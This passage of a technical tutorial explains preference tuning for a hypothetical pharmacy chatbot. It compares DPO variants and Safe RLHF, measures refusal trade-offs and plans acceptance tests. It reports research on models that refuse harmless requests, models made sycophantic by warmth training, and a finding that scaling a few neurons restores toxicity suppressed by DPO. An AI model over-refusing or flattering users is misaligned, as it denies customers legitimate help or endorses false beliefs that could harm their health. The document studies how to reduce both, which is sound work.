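Exaggeration is the easiest side effect to notice. In Zhu's study, a much larger model was prompted with a character's favourite words and asked to restyle a remark about having no special weekend plans and continuing to train. It added alchemy and a contract with the character's homeland. Its style score was 0.958, but its combined score was only 0.194 because it kept so little of the original meaning. Human raters still found its sentences the most natural, so raters need to check replies against the facts as well as judge whether they sound right.

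Maiya and colleagues' personas show a milder version of this. When asked whether it was normal to call the police about a neighbour's barking dog, the nonchalant Llama model trained with DPO alone gave a relaxed answer that mentioned noise rules, animal control and the police as a last resort. After both stages, it suggested a chat through the fence and advised the user to "just roll with it". This is a single example, but strengthening the manner of a pharmacy's AI assistant could likewise make it drop a warning.

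Doan and colleagues found that telling a model to use its quirks in only a quarter of messages had no consistent effect on over-styled text, but limiting it to two persona markers per message, such as a greeting and an emoji, did work. The pharmacy could apply a similar per-message limit to its chosen replies.

Repetition across replies is harder to see because each reply looks fine on its own. If most of the chosen replies open with "Good that you checked first", DPO with a low beta could make that opening almost universal, and a customer who asks four questions would read it four times. The remedy is to vary the openings in the chosen replies and, after each run, count the most common openings in a hundred new answers. Training can also leave existing patterns unchanged. The original Llama model kept writing haiku about winter, and the humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after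 DPO. Its subject changed to popcorn only after the second stage.

Flattery is the most dangerous of the three at a pharmacy, because a warm reply can become agreement. *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained for warmth made more factual errors than the originals and were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. The study used SFT, so it doesn't show whether DPO has the same effect. DPO might do better if the rejected replies included warm ones that were inaccurate or sycophantic. It could do worse if the warmer reply were preferred in every triple, as OpenAI's experience with user ratings of GPT-4o suggests.

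The loving persona offers some indirect evidence, since its training included DPO. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions, the loving versions of Llama and Gemma scored about the same as the originals or slightly better. Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, well outside the margin of error. But it fell almost as far with the flourishing persona, which is supposed to tell hard truths, so warmth was probably not the cause. The test also included no questions from unhappy users, with whom Ibrahim and colleagues saw the greatest harm.

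The pharmacy can train against flattery with triples in which both replies are equally warm. Suppose a customer writes, "I've had an awful week and my back hurts. Ibuprofen can't affect my blood pressure, can it?" Both replies could begin "I'm sorry it's been such a hard week". The chosen one then explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and the rejected one agrees there is nothing to worry about.

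Changing a model's tone can also change how much it helps. Asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model only declined, while its sarcastic version declined and added that there are plenty of legal supplements. Maiya and colleagues count both as refusals in different styles. A pharmacist would consider recommending supplements to be advice and would want to approve it.

### One voice in three tones

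The pharmacy's voice uses short sentences and everyday words. Its tone should be cheerful about a parcel, gentle with a worried customer and direct in an emergency. Both replies in each triple below keep the voice and the facts, but the rejected reply has the wrong tone for the situation.

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| My order came a day early, thank you! | *Cheerful:* Lovely, thanks for telling us! Everything you ordered should be in the box. If anything is missing, reply here and we'll sort it out. | *Direct:* Open and check it now. Everything you ordered should be in the box. If anything is missing, reply here and we'll sort it out. |
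| I'm worried about taking ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets. | *Gentle:* It makes sense to be worried, and it's good you asked. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood pressure tablets work less well. Please speak to our pharmacist before you take any. | *Cheerful:* Great question, and it's a nice easy one to sort out! Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood pressure tablets work less well. Please speak to our pharmacist before you take any. |
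| My little boy has just swallowed some of my tablets. | *Direct:* Call emergency services now, even if he seems well. Keep the packet with you so you can read out the name and strength. I'm sorry, this must be frightening. | *Gentle:* I'm sorry, this must be frightening. Call emergency services now, even if he seems well. Keep the packet with you so you can read out the name and strength. |

The two replies in each row have the same number of words, and in the last row they have the same sentences in a different order. Sympathy is welcome there, but the parent should read the instruction first. A pair this similar may carry a high risk of likelihood displacement, so the staff should check its CHES score and add emergency pairs with a clearer contrast.

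Each tone is chosen once and rejected once, so the model can't lower the loss on all three triples just by becoming more cheerful or more gentle everywhere. It has to use the prompt to pick the tone. The staff can keep this balance in a larger set by writing two triples for each situation, one against each wrong tone. Three situations then give six triples, with every tone chosen twice and rejected twice.

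The prompts need the same care, because the model could learn to copy the customer's mood instead of responding to what has happened. The happy customer above uses an exclamation mark and the worried one says she is worried. So the set should also include messages whose tone doesn't match their content, such as a flat "parcel arrived" and "haha, my toddler just ate six of my pills", which still needs the direct reply.

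## Tuning when the model refuses, helps or helps in part

Unlike triples for tone, which change how the assistant says something, triples for safety posture change whether it says it, or how much of it. The pharmacy needs four kinds of pair for this and has already written one of them.

### Four kinds of pair

| Pair | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusal pair:* a refusal over harmful help | How can I change the number on my prescription so you send me more tablets? | I can't help with altering a prescription. If your tablets aren't controlling the pain, our pharmacist can talk it through with you today. | Instructions for altering it |
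| *Help pair:* help over a needless refusal | How do I get the number of tablets on my prescription changed? | Ask the surgery that wrote it. If your doctor agrees, they can issue a new prescription, and we'll send the new amount. | I'm sorry, but I can't help with changing a prescription. |
| *Bounded pair:* limited help over either extreme | Is it safe to take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets? | The careful reply, which gives the known risk and a referral to the pharmacist | The disclaimer in one triple, the breezy reassurance in another |
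| *Manner pair:* a plain refusal over a lecturing one | How can I change the number on my prescription so you send me more tablets? | The same refusal as in the refusal pair | I can't help with altering a prescription. That is fraud, and you should be ashamed of asking. Please think about the consequences of your behaviour. |

The two ibuprofen triples from the start are bounded pairs. Together they express the kind of policy behind OpenAI's safe completions.

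Manner pairs matter because some customers who ask alarming questions are innocent. A man who has run out of tablets and words his message badly doesn't deserve an accusation of fraud. But both replies in a manner pair are refusals, so the staff should mix only a few manner pairs into a large set of refusal pairs, to reduce the risk of the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found.

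### Measuring both errors at once

A model can refuse benign requests or fail to refuse harmful ones, so describing its safety posture takes two numbers. Its *operating point* is (B, H), where B is the percentage of benign requests it refuses and H is the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. The ideal is (0, 100), while a model that refuses everything is at (100, 100) and one that refuses nothing is at (0, 0).

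One version of the assistant is better than another on this measure if its B is lower and its H is at least as high. More often, a change improves one number and worsens the other. Refusal pairs should raise H and may also raise B. Help pairs should lower B and may also lower H. Manner pairs should change neither.

The measure works poorly for bounded pairs. The careful ibuprofen reply and the breezy one both count as non-refusals, so an assistant could shift from one to the other without changing its operating point. The staff still have to read the replies to detect such a shift.

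### What refusal pairs teach on their own

If the pharmacy wrote only refusal pairs, every chosen reply would be a refusal and no rejected reply would be. The rule "pick the refusal" would then score 100% in the audit described earlier. A model could satisfy every label by refusing more often whatever the prompt, because the data would contain no example in which refusing is wrong.

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tried the equivalent with SFT by training chat models on refusals alone. The table shows three of their five models.

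| Updates | ALLaM 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (19.3, 86.0) | (10.4, 79.9) | (8.2, 70.0) |
| 5 | (30.0, 92.3) | (26.5, 92.7) | (9.4, 74.2) |
| 10 | (99.9, 100) | (100, 100) | (18.4, 92.0) |
| 20 | (100, 100) | (100, 100) | (65.6, 99.7) |
| 30 | (99.9, 100) | (100, 100) | (85.4, 99.8) |

Each update used 32 examples, so 320 refusals were enough to make two of these models refuse almost everything. Qwen changed more slowly and was at a reasonable operating point after ten updates, but it performed badly after twenty. Stopping early is therefore a poor substitute for including examples in which the model helps.

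The researchers didn't repeat this with DPO. The closest evidence comes from Cherednichenko and Klypa, who used DPO to train eight models on pairs of a safe reply and an unsafe one. The models refused an average of 1.9% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming after SFT, and 31.7% after DPO. This is far from total refusal, perhaps because a safe reply need not be a refusal, but it would still make an assistant very annoying. Such refusals also rose mostly during DPO in Apertus 1.5.

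### The same triples, opposite results

Zbib and colleagues then tested DPO on a more balanced dataset. They first ran SFT on mixtures of helpful answers and refusals. For each model, they chose the version with the lowest B among those with an H of at least 90%. A mixture with only 5% refusals gave the best result for four of the five models. Raising the share of refusals to 30% took Qwen 7B to (30.6, 96.0), so the model mostly applied the extra refusals to harmless prompts.

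The DPO stage used 10,000 refusal pairs and 10,000 help pairs, with a beta of 0.1 and full training at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. The researchers tested every version on AraSafe, a set of 10,823 benign and 1,254 harmful prompts that people wrote in Arabic, none of which appeared in the training data. A smaller language model, Qwen3Guard, classified each reply as a refusal or not.

| Model | Original | After SFT | After DPO |
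|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | (8.3, 69.9) | (18.6, 92.4) | (13.7, 89.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | (9.5, 71.1) | (22.6, 92.8) | (17.9, 86.1) |
| ALLaM 7B | (19.4, 86.2) | (16.5, 92.3) | (16.3, 88.1) |
| Llama 3 8B | (10.6, 79.6) | (22.0, 92.8) | (31.3, 96.2) |

DPO made the two Qwen models and ALLaM refuse less and Llama refuse more, although all four had the same triples and settings. The fifth model, Fanar, has no comparable measurement. The difference in direction is probably real, though nobody has explained it. Although the DPO runs used a single random seed, the researchers ran DPO three times on each model with the data file in different orders, and the three results for each model were within a point of each other on both measures.

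In an earlier round, the benign half of the data consisted of pairs of two helpful answers, so no triple marked a refusal as the wrong answer. Using ten thousand help pairs instead, which do reject refusals, did little to lower B. In the earlier round, B was only about a point higher than with help pairs for Qwen 7B and ALLaM, much the same for Qwen 3B, and three points *lower* for Llama. This is probably because the benign prompts came from a general collection. If the model would hardly ever have refused them, a triple that rejects a refusal has little to correct.

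In the earlier round, two Llama runs used the same triples in differently ordered files but ended far apart, at (29.5, 94.9) and (74.8, 89.3). The software probably reshuffled the data anyway, so the file order may not explain the difference. A pharmacy should measure every run, even one that repeats a recipe that worked before.

### What a missed refusal would have to cost

Neither version of Qwen 7B is better in every respect, so the choice depends on how many requests are harmful and how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful.

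| | SFT version | DPO version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests refused, of 99,000 | 18,414 | 13,563 | 4,851 fewer |
| Harmful requests refused, of 1,000 | 924 | 895 | 29 fewer |

DPO spares 4,851 customers a wrong refusal and misses 29 more refusals that it should have made. The SFT version is better only if a miss costs more than 4,851/29, or about 167, times as much as a wrong refusal. If $q$ is the share of harmful requests, the general formula for this break-even cost is

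$$\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{\Delta B}{\Delta H}$$

where $\Delta B$ and $\Delta H$ are the differences between the two versions in percentage points. With 10% harmful requests, the break-even cost for Qwen 7B falls to 15. With 1%, it is about 69 for Qwen 3B and only 5 for ALLaM, whose DPO version gives up four points of H and gets almost nothing in return. For Llama the question is reversed. DPO adds 9,207 wrong refusals and 34 right ones, so it is worth using only if a miss costs more than 271 times as much.

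A pharmacy could well accept a ratio of 167, because a customer who gets a needless refusal about sun cream loses a minute, while one who gets instructions for misusing a medicine could die. The pharmacy can also weight errors differently for each subject and compute separate ratios. Its choice of target matters as much as its choice of method. If it required an H of 95% instead of 90%, the lowest B among the tested SFT versions of Qwen 7B would rise from 18.6% to 27.3%.

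Not every miss does harm. Zbib and colleagues had two people read 300 replies, 44 of which failed to effectively refuse a harmful prompt. Of these 44, 25 gave harmful help, nine were muddled refusals that still revealed some information, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe. If the same proportions applied to Qwen's 29 extra misses, about 16 or 17 would be harmful answers, and each would have to be nearly 300 times as bad as a wrong refusal before SFT became the better choice.

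The audit also found errors in the automatic judge's labels. On a balanced subset of the sample, the judge's labels gave an operating point of (16.7, 82.0), while the human readers' labels gave (23.3, 76.7). These gaps are larger than the changes DPO made to Qwen 7B. The comparison between the model before and after DPO therefore holds only if the judge makes similar mistakes on both versions, which is plausible but unproven.

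### Why models refuse harmless requests

A harmful prompt consists mostly of harmless words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. The phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but if the training data pairs the request with a refusal, the model can come to associate those phrases with refusing. The researchers call such phrases *refusal triggers*.

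To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else. A request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for legal ways to open the cabinet. They used an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which had refused only 3.6% of these cleaned prompts before training. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included general helpful examples, it refused 71% of them, and 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped several of the original details. The closer a harmless prompt was to a harmful one in the training data, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

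Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of over-refusal inside Llama 2 7B. At layer 13, the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and of harmless but alarming ones formed visibly separate groups, but the groups increasingly overlapped in later layers. Some information about which prompts were harmless seems to have been present at layer 13 and then partly lost.

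Their second finding concerns gradients. Training examples in which a model refuses harmful prompts tend to push the parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up. Helpful answers to alarming prompts push in more varied directions. Take one harmless prompt and let $m$ be the log-probability of refusing it minus that of helping. If $g_r$ is the gradient of the SFT loss for refusing, $g_h$ the gradient for helping, and $\bar g$ the average gradient of the harmful examples, an update with learning rate $\eta$ changes $m$ by approximately

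$$\eta\,(g_r - g_h)\cdot\bar g$$

In the model studied, $\bar g$ was more closely aligned with $g_r$ than with $g_h$, so learning to refuse harmful prompts also made the model more likely to refuse this harmless one. A single update has a tiny effect, but if each one added 0.04 to $m$, a hundred would multiply the odds of refusing rather than helping by about 55.

Both studies used SFT, and Xue and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but neither tested DPO. The explanations probably apply to DPO too, because its gradient for a refusal pair contains the same push towards the refusal. It also pushes the model away from the harmful answer. Harmful and helpful answers share many words, such as "First" and "you will need", so the second push may make the model less likely to give instructions of any kind.

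### Matching harmless prompts to harmful ones

Xue and colleagues also tested a possible remedy that needs no new loss function. They paired each of their cleaned prompts with a helpful answer, trained on the pairs, and compared this with training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The columns for harmless prompts show refusals, and the last column shows harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench that the model did not refuse.

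| Llama 3, uncensored | General chat | School mathematics | Hard part of OR-Bench | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and about 22,000 general examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The model refused nearly every school mathematics problem after tuning on general examples, but hardly any after tuning on about a ninetieth as many matched examples. But even with matched examples, it still refused far more harmless chat and OR-Bench prompts than it had originally, and it let more harmful prompts through. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would miss a politely worded refusal.

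This may explain why the help pairs in the Arabic study achieved so little. Their rejected responses were refusals of ordinary prompts, while the refusals that needed correcting were presumably of prompts that resembled harmful ones. The pharmacy's help pair about getting a prescription changed is a matched pair, because it keeps the subject and most of the wording of the refusal pair but removes the dishonesty. The staff can write one for every refusal pair in a few minutes each, and a pharmacist should check that the reworded request is harmless.

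Chen and colleagues propose a more technical fix called GOAL. For each harmless but alarming example, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the main directions of the refusal gradients, so that the two kinds of training interfere less. An additional loss term keeps the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts apart. They claim that GOAL improves on the next-best method by up to 14% in avoiding over-refusal and 1.2% in safety, in relative terms. GOAL requires gradients for individual examples, which ordinary training software doesn't keep, so the pharmacy should try matched prompts first.

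### SafeDPO

Other researchers have kept the triples and changed the DPO loss. SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs an extra label on each reply that says whether it is safe. If the labeller preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, the method swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the triple. With $h$ equal to 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\text{margin} - \Delta\,(h_l - h_w)\big)$$

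When a safe reply is preferred to an unsafe one, the margin has to exceed the offset $\Delta$ before the loss becomes small. At a margin of 1.2, ordinary DPO gives a triple a weight of 0.23 in the gradient. An offset of 2 raises the weight to 0.69, so the triple still affects training strongly at a margin where its effect under ordinary DPO would have begun to fade.

If a labeller at the pharmacy preferred the breezy ibuprofen reply to the disclaimer, SafeDPO would reverse that label, as the pharmacists would want. But SafeDPO adds no offset to help pairs, because both replies are safe. It therefore trains the model more strongly to refuse than to avoid needless refusals, and nothing in the loss corrects the imbalance.

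### B-DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the idea that a model may grasp one reply in a pair better than the other and then overfit to it. They measure this with mutual information, $I$, which here is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt minus its uncertainty with the prompt. On unsafe requests, the safe replies tended to score higher. Their method, B-DPO, gives the better-understood reply less weight:

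$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\lambda_w\beta\rho(y_w) - \lambda_l\beta\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \lambda_w = \frac{2I_l^{k}}{I_w^{k}+I_l^{k}}, \quad \lambda_l = \frac{2I_w^{k}}{I_w^{k}+I_l^{k}}$$

The exponent $k$ is 1.5, and another factor keeps the overall gradient as strong as in DPO. If the refusal's mutual information is twice the harmful answer's, the refusal gets a weight of 0.52 and the harmful answer 1.48.

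They trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in StrongReject that received a safe reply.

| Model | Original | DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | 80.5 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 92.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1 | 70.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 67.5 | 78.9 | 80.5 | 85.6 |

Scores on school mathematics hardly changed. But the researchers used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that also includes safe prompts to detect over-refusal. Their results therefore show something close to H but leave B unknown, because a model that had simply become overcautious would have produced the same scores.

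The unequal weights can also make B-DPO give a larger margin to a state in which the chosen reply has become less likely. In the two later states of the ibuprofen triple, the chosen and rejected log-ratios were +2 and −10 in the first and −3 and −15 in the second. DPO gave both states a margin of 1.2, but the weights above give the first a margin of 1.58 and the second 2.06. A developer who uses B-DPO should therefore monitor the chosen log-probability closely.

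### Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa designed Suan to avoid both over-refusal and likelihood displacement. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Suan}} = -\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) + \tau\big) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\log\cosh\frac{\rho(y)}{2}$$

The first part compares the replies' probabilities without using the reference model. It has almost no further effect once the chosen reply is clearly more likely. The second part is zero when a reply's probability matches its probability under the reference model, and it grows as the probability moves away from that value in either direction.

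In the ibuprofen triple, the chosen reply starts 4 below the rejected one in log-probability. With $\tau$ at 1, the first part gives the triple a weight of 0.95. When the chosen reply is 8 ahead, the weight is about 0.0001, compared with 0.23 under DPO. At a beta of 0.1, Suan's total loss is 0.47 for the later state in which the chosen reply became more likely and 0.77 for the other. Suan's loss also has a minimum. If the two log-probabilities could move freely, training on this triple would settle with the chosen reply up by about 3 and the rejected one down by about 3.

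The direct comparison brings back a problem with length. A short refusal is usually far more probable than a long harmful answer, so the first part may give a refusal pair almost no weight, as if the model had already learned it. In a help pair, where the chosen answer is long and the rejected refusal is short, the weight may stay close to 1 for the whole run. This would make the model refuse less and resist attacks less, which fits the published results. The table gives averages over the eight models.

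| Training | Successful attacks (HarmBench) | Harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

Suan refused about an eighth as many harmless prompts as DPO, but attacks against it succeeded more than twice as often. It was less safe than DPO in 31 of 32 comparisons across four attack benchmarks and eight models. On average, Suan did better than IPO on both measures. Compared with DPO, it only trades safety for fewer refusals of harmless prompts, and a moderation service might prefer DPO's balance.

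Cherednichenko and Klypa also varied beta on Llama 3.1. At 0.01, DPO's replies became incoherent, so its safety score at that setting is meaningless. Raising beta in Suan steadily brought the model closer to its reference. At every value tested, Suan refused fewer harmless prompts and gave more helpful answers than DPO and SafeDPO. A predictable setting would help a pharmacy adjust its assistant a little at a time.

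The researchers who invented each method also ran the tests and chose the settings for its rivals. Suan's developers tuned $\tau$ on three of the benchmarks they used in their final comparison and left the other methods at published defaults. They also trained adapters at a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, which is 40 times the highest rate that Zhao and colleagues used. This rate may have made DPO and SafeDPO change the models much more than a careful developer would allow. SafeDPO badly damaged the helpfulness of several models in the Suan tests, whereas it left mathematics scores almost unchanged in the B-DPO tests. The benchmarks differ, but the settings are a likely cause, and an independent comparison with every method properly tuned would be more informative than either set of results.

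### Safe RLHF and a separate price for harm

Reward-based training can keep helpfulness and safety apart for longer. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm. The policy then maximises the reward while keeping the cost under a limit. A standard way to do this is to maximise

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)$$

and to raise $\lambda$ whenever the policy's average cost is over the limit, and lower it when there is room to spare.

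Suppose the models score the pharmacy's three ibuprofen replies as follows:

| Reply | Reward | Cost | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 22.5 |
| Disclaimer | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 24.5 |
| Breezy | 3.0 | +1.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | −17.0 |

With no penalty on harm, the breezy reply scores highest. With a moderate penalty, the careful reply does. With an extreme penalty, the disclaimer scores highest because the cost model rates it as very slightly safer, so over-refusal in this scheme results from penalising harm too heavily.

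With Safe RLHF, the pharmacy could change $\lambda$ or the limit and retrain without relabelling anything. With DPO, the weight on harm is implicit in the mixture of triples, so changing it means adding or removing pairs. However, Safe RLHF needs two scoring models and a full reinforcement learning setup, and a mistake in the cost model would affect every reply it scores.

### Requests in another language or script

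Safety training may not carry over to other ways of writing the same language. Many Arabic speakers type in Arabizi, which uses Latin letters and numerals. Zbib and colleagues tested this with a separate set of 730 prompts. The original Qwen 7B refused 88.6% of the harmful prompts in standard Arabic and 30.0% of the same prompts in Arabizi. SFT in standard Arabic raised the refusal rate in Arabizi to 43.3%.

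Llama instead refused too many benign prompts, 16.0% in standard Arabic and 49.6% in Arabizi, and SFT raised the Arabizi rate to 57.1%. No model reached an H of 90% in Arabizi, although all five had either passed 90% on AraSafe or missed it by less than a point.

The exact figures are uncertain. GPT-4o-mini wrote the Arabizi versions, and human readers found 22 of 30 sampled prompts natural or mostly natural. The automatic judge was right about only 77.5% of Arabizi replies in the audit. But the drop from 88.6% to 30.0% is too large for these problems alone to explain. The study didn't measure DPO on this set.

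A pharmacy whose customers write in Polish or in text-message spelling should measure (B, H) separately for each. If either result is poor, the staff can rewrite some refusal pairs and their matched help pairs in that language or spelling. Rewriting only the refusal pairs in Polish would train the model to refuse messages because they are in Polish.

### A first mixture for the pharmacy

The audit formula gives a starting point for the mix of pairs. Suppose the staff write 200 refusal pairs, 100 help pairs, 100 bounded pairs against disclaimers and 100 against breezy replies. A refusal is then the chosen reply in 200 pairs and the rejected reply in another 200. Always picking the refusal would be right in half of those 400 pairs, as would always avoiding it, so the model has to use the request to decide. Adding 20 manner pairs doesn't change this balance, because both replies in each pair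 are refusals.

The help pairs should match the refusal pairs in subject and wording. Otherwise the model could learn to refuse every question about a subject such as prescriptions, even if the dataset balances help and refusal overall.

A pharmacist will probably write the refusals, while the harmful answers will have to come from elsewhere, such as a public safety dataset. The writer's habits would then predict the label, as they did in the experiments with two models. It is better to sample several replies from the untuned assistant and, where it produces both refusals and unsafe answers, use those. A pharmacist can then edit the refusals into the house voice and give the needless refusals in the help pairs the same voice, so that a friendly style doesn't become a sign of refusing.

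After the first run, the staff should measure B and H on prompts they have set aside. If B is too high, they can add help pairs that match the requests the assistant wrongly refused. If H is too low, they can add refusal pairs on the subjects it missed, each with its matched help pair. A mixture that suited one model may not suit its replacement, since the same 20,000 triples made Qwen more willing to answer and Llama less willing.

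## Testing whether the change holds

The pharmacy's staff have chosen a saved version of the model by reading its answers to 50 prompts. Before this version replaces the current assistant, it should pass an acceptance test on prompts that nobody used for training or for choosing between versions. The new version and the current assistant should both write replies to these prompts, because replies are what customers will read, and accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to their quality.

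### What pair accuracy leaves out

Pair accuracy depends only on the two replies in each triple, and the assistant might never write either of them. In the ibuprofen example, the chosen reply initially had a log-probability of −42, a probability of less than one in $10^{18}$. Nearly all the probability is on replies that pair accuracy doesn't measure, so a model could score 100% and still write something that appears in no triple.

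Held-out triples also share the incidental patterns of the training triples. If the chosen replies are longer in one set, they are probably longer in the other, and a model that has learned only to prefer length will do well on both. Curci and colleagues saw accuracy on pairs rise while the models got worse. A low score on held-out triples is more informative than a high one because it shows that the training hardly worked.

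### Comparing replies

To test voice, the old and new assistants answer the same 200 prompts, and a judge decides which reply fits the specification better without knowing which assistant wrote it. Some judges favour whichever reply comes first, so the judge should see each pair in both orders. Suppose the new assistant wins in both orders on 96 prompts, the old one wins in both on 54, and the verdict changes with the order on the other 50. Counting each of those 50 as half a win gives the new assistant 121 out of 200, or 60.5%. If neither assistant fit the specification better overall, the score would usually fall between 43% and 57%.

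Pharmacists should check the judge by reading about 200 of the replies, half from each assistant, and recording their verdicts before seeing the judge's. Even established judges can give conflicting verdicts on the same text. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared an uncensored model with one trained on fixed refusals. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 92.5% of the first model's replies to harmful prompts and 44.6% of the second's. GPT-4o, using a published scoring guide, rated the second model slightly more harmful (0.290 against 0.261).

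The same team gave a judge short refusals and refusals padded with empty words, and found that length alone didn't earn a better score. The pharmacy could include similar decoys, such as a very warm reply with the warning removed.

The human check also lets the staff correct the measured refusal rate for the judge's errors. If the judge detects 90% of real refusals and wrongly labels 2% of other replies as refusals, a measured rate of 10% implies a true rate of (10 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 9.1%. The staff should estimate the judge's errors separately for each assistant, because a judge that detects the old curt refusals may miss the new polite ones.

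Some tests should be whole conversations. The staff can write scripts of five customer messages in which the customer presses for a simple yes, or mentions an emergency only at the end. Fixed scripts make the two assistants easy to compare, but a later message may not fit what the assistant has just said. Using a language model to play the customer avoids this problem but adds random variation.

The acceptance test should also include the refusal tests in the other languages and spellings customers use, as well as tasks that no triple covers, such as sorting incoming messages.

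### How many prompts

If a model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the 95% interval for its true refusal rate is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model refuses 10% of 500 benign prompts, the margin of error is 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 7.4% to 12.6%. A second model that refused 8% of another 500 prompts might be no better.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, when each model answers its own independent sample, the pharmacy needs about

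$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts for each model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call the power. For a fall from 10% to 8%, $n$ is about 3,200.

Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces this number. Some prompts are more likely than others to provoke a refusal, and with separate samples, one model may get more of them by luck. With shared prompts, both models face the same difficulty, and only the prompts on which they differ affect the comparison. If $b$ is the share that only the old model refuses and $c$ the share that only the new one refuses, the number of prompts is about

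$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

In each row of this table, the refusal rate falls from 10% to 8%.

| Only the old model refuses | Only the new model refuses | Shared prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 7.2% | 3,200 |
| 5% | 3% | 1,560 |
| 3% | 1% | 780 |

In the first row, the two models' refusals are unrelated, so testing both on the same prompts gains nothing. A tuned model usually refuses many of the same prompts as its predecessor, so the lower rows are more realistic.

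Near-duplicate prompts increase the margin of error. Suppose the 500 prompts are 50 variations on each of ten questions, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then $1 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.9$ times as large as it would be with independent prompts. The 500 prompts give about as much information as 85 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 2.6 points to 6.4.

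### What DPO changes inside the model

An acceptance test covers what the model writes under ordinary conditions, so it can't show whether the old behaviour is gone or just unlikely. To find out, researchers have looked inside the model.

Each layer of a model adds something to its activations, written here as the vector $x$. Part of each layer consists of thousands of neurons, which together add

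$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \varphi(k_i \cdot x)$$

Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds in proportion to its response $m_i$. The function $\varphi$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses this description to study DPO in GPT-2 medium, a small model. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect toxic text from the model's internal numbers, then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Several of these vectors promoted swear words or insults.

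Next they ran DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet none of the parameters had changed much, including the toxic value vectors. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted $x$ so that the toxic neurons responded less.

The model therefore kept its ability to write toxic text. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score returned to 0.458. In a simplified example, if DPO reduces $k \cdot x$ from 0.5 to 0.05, the neuron contributes a tenth as much as before, and multiplying its key by ten restores $k \cdot x$ to 0.5.

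Later work revised part of this account. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average responses after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, so quieter toxic neurons can't be the main explanation.

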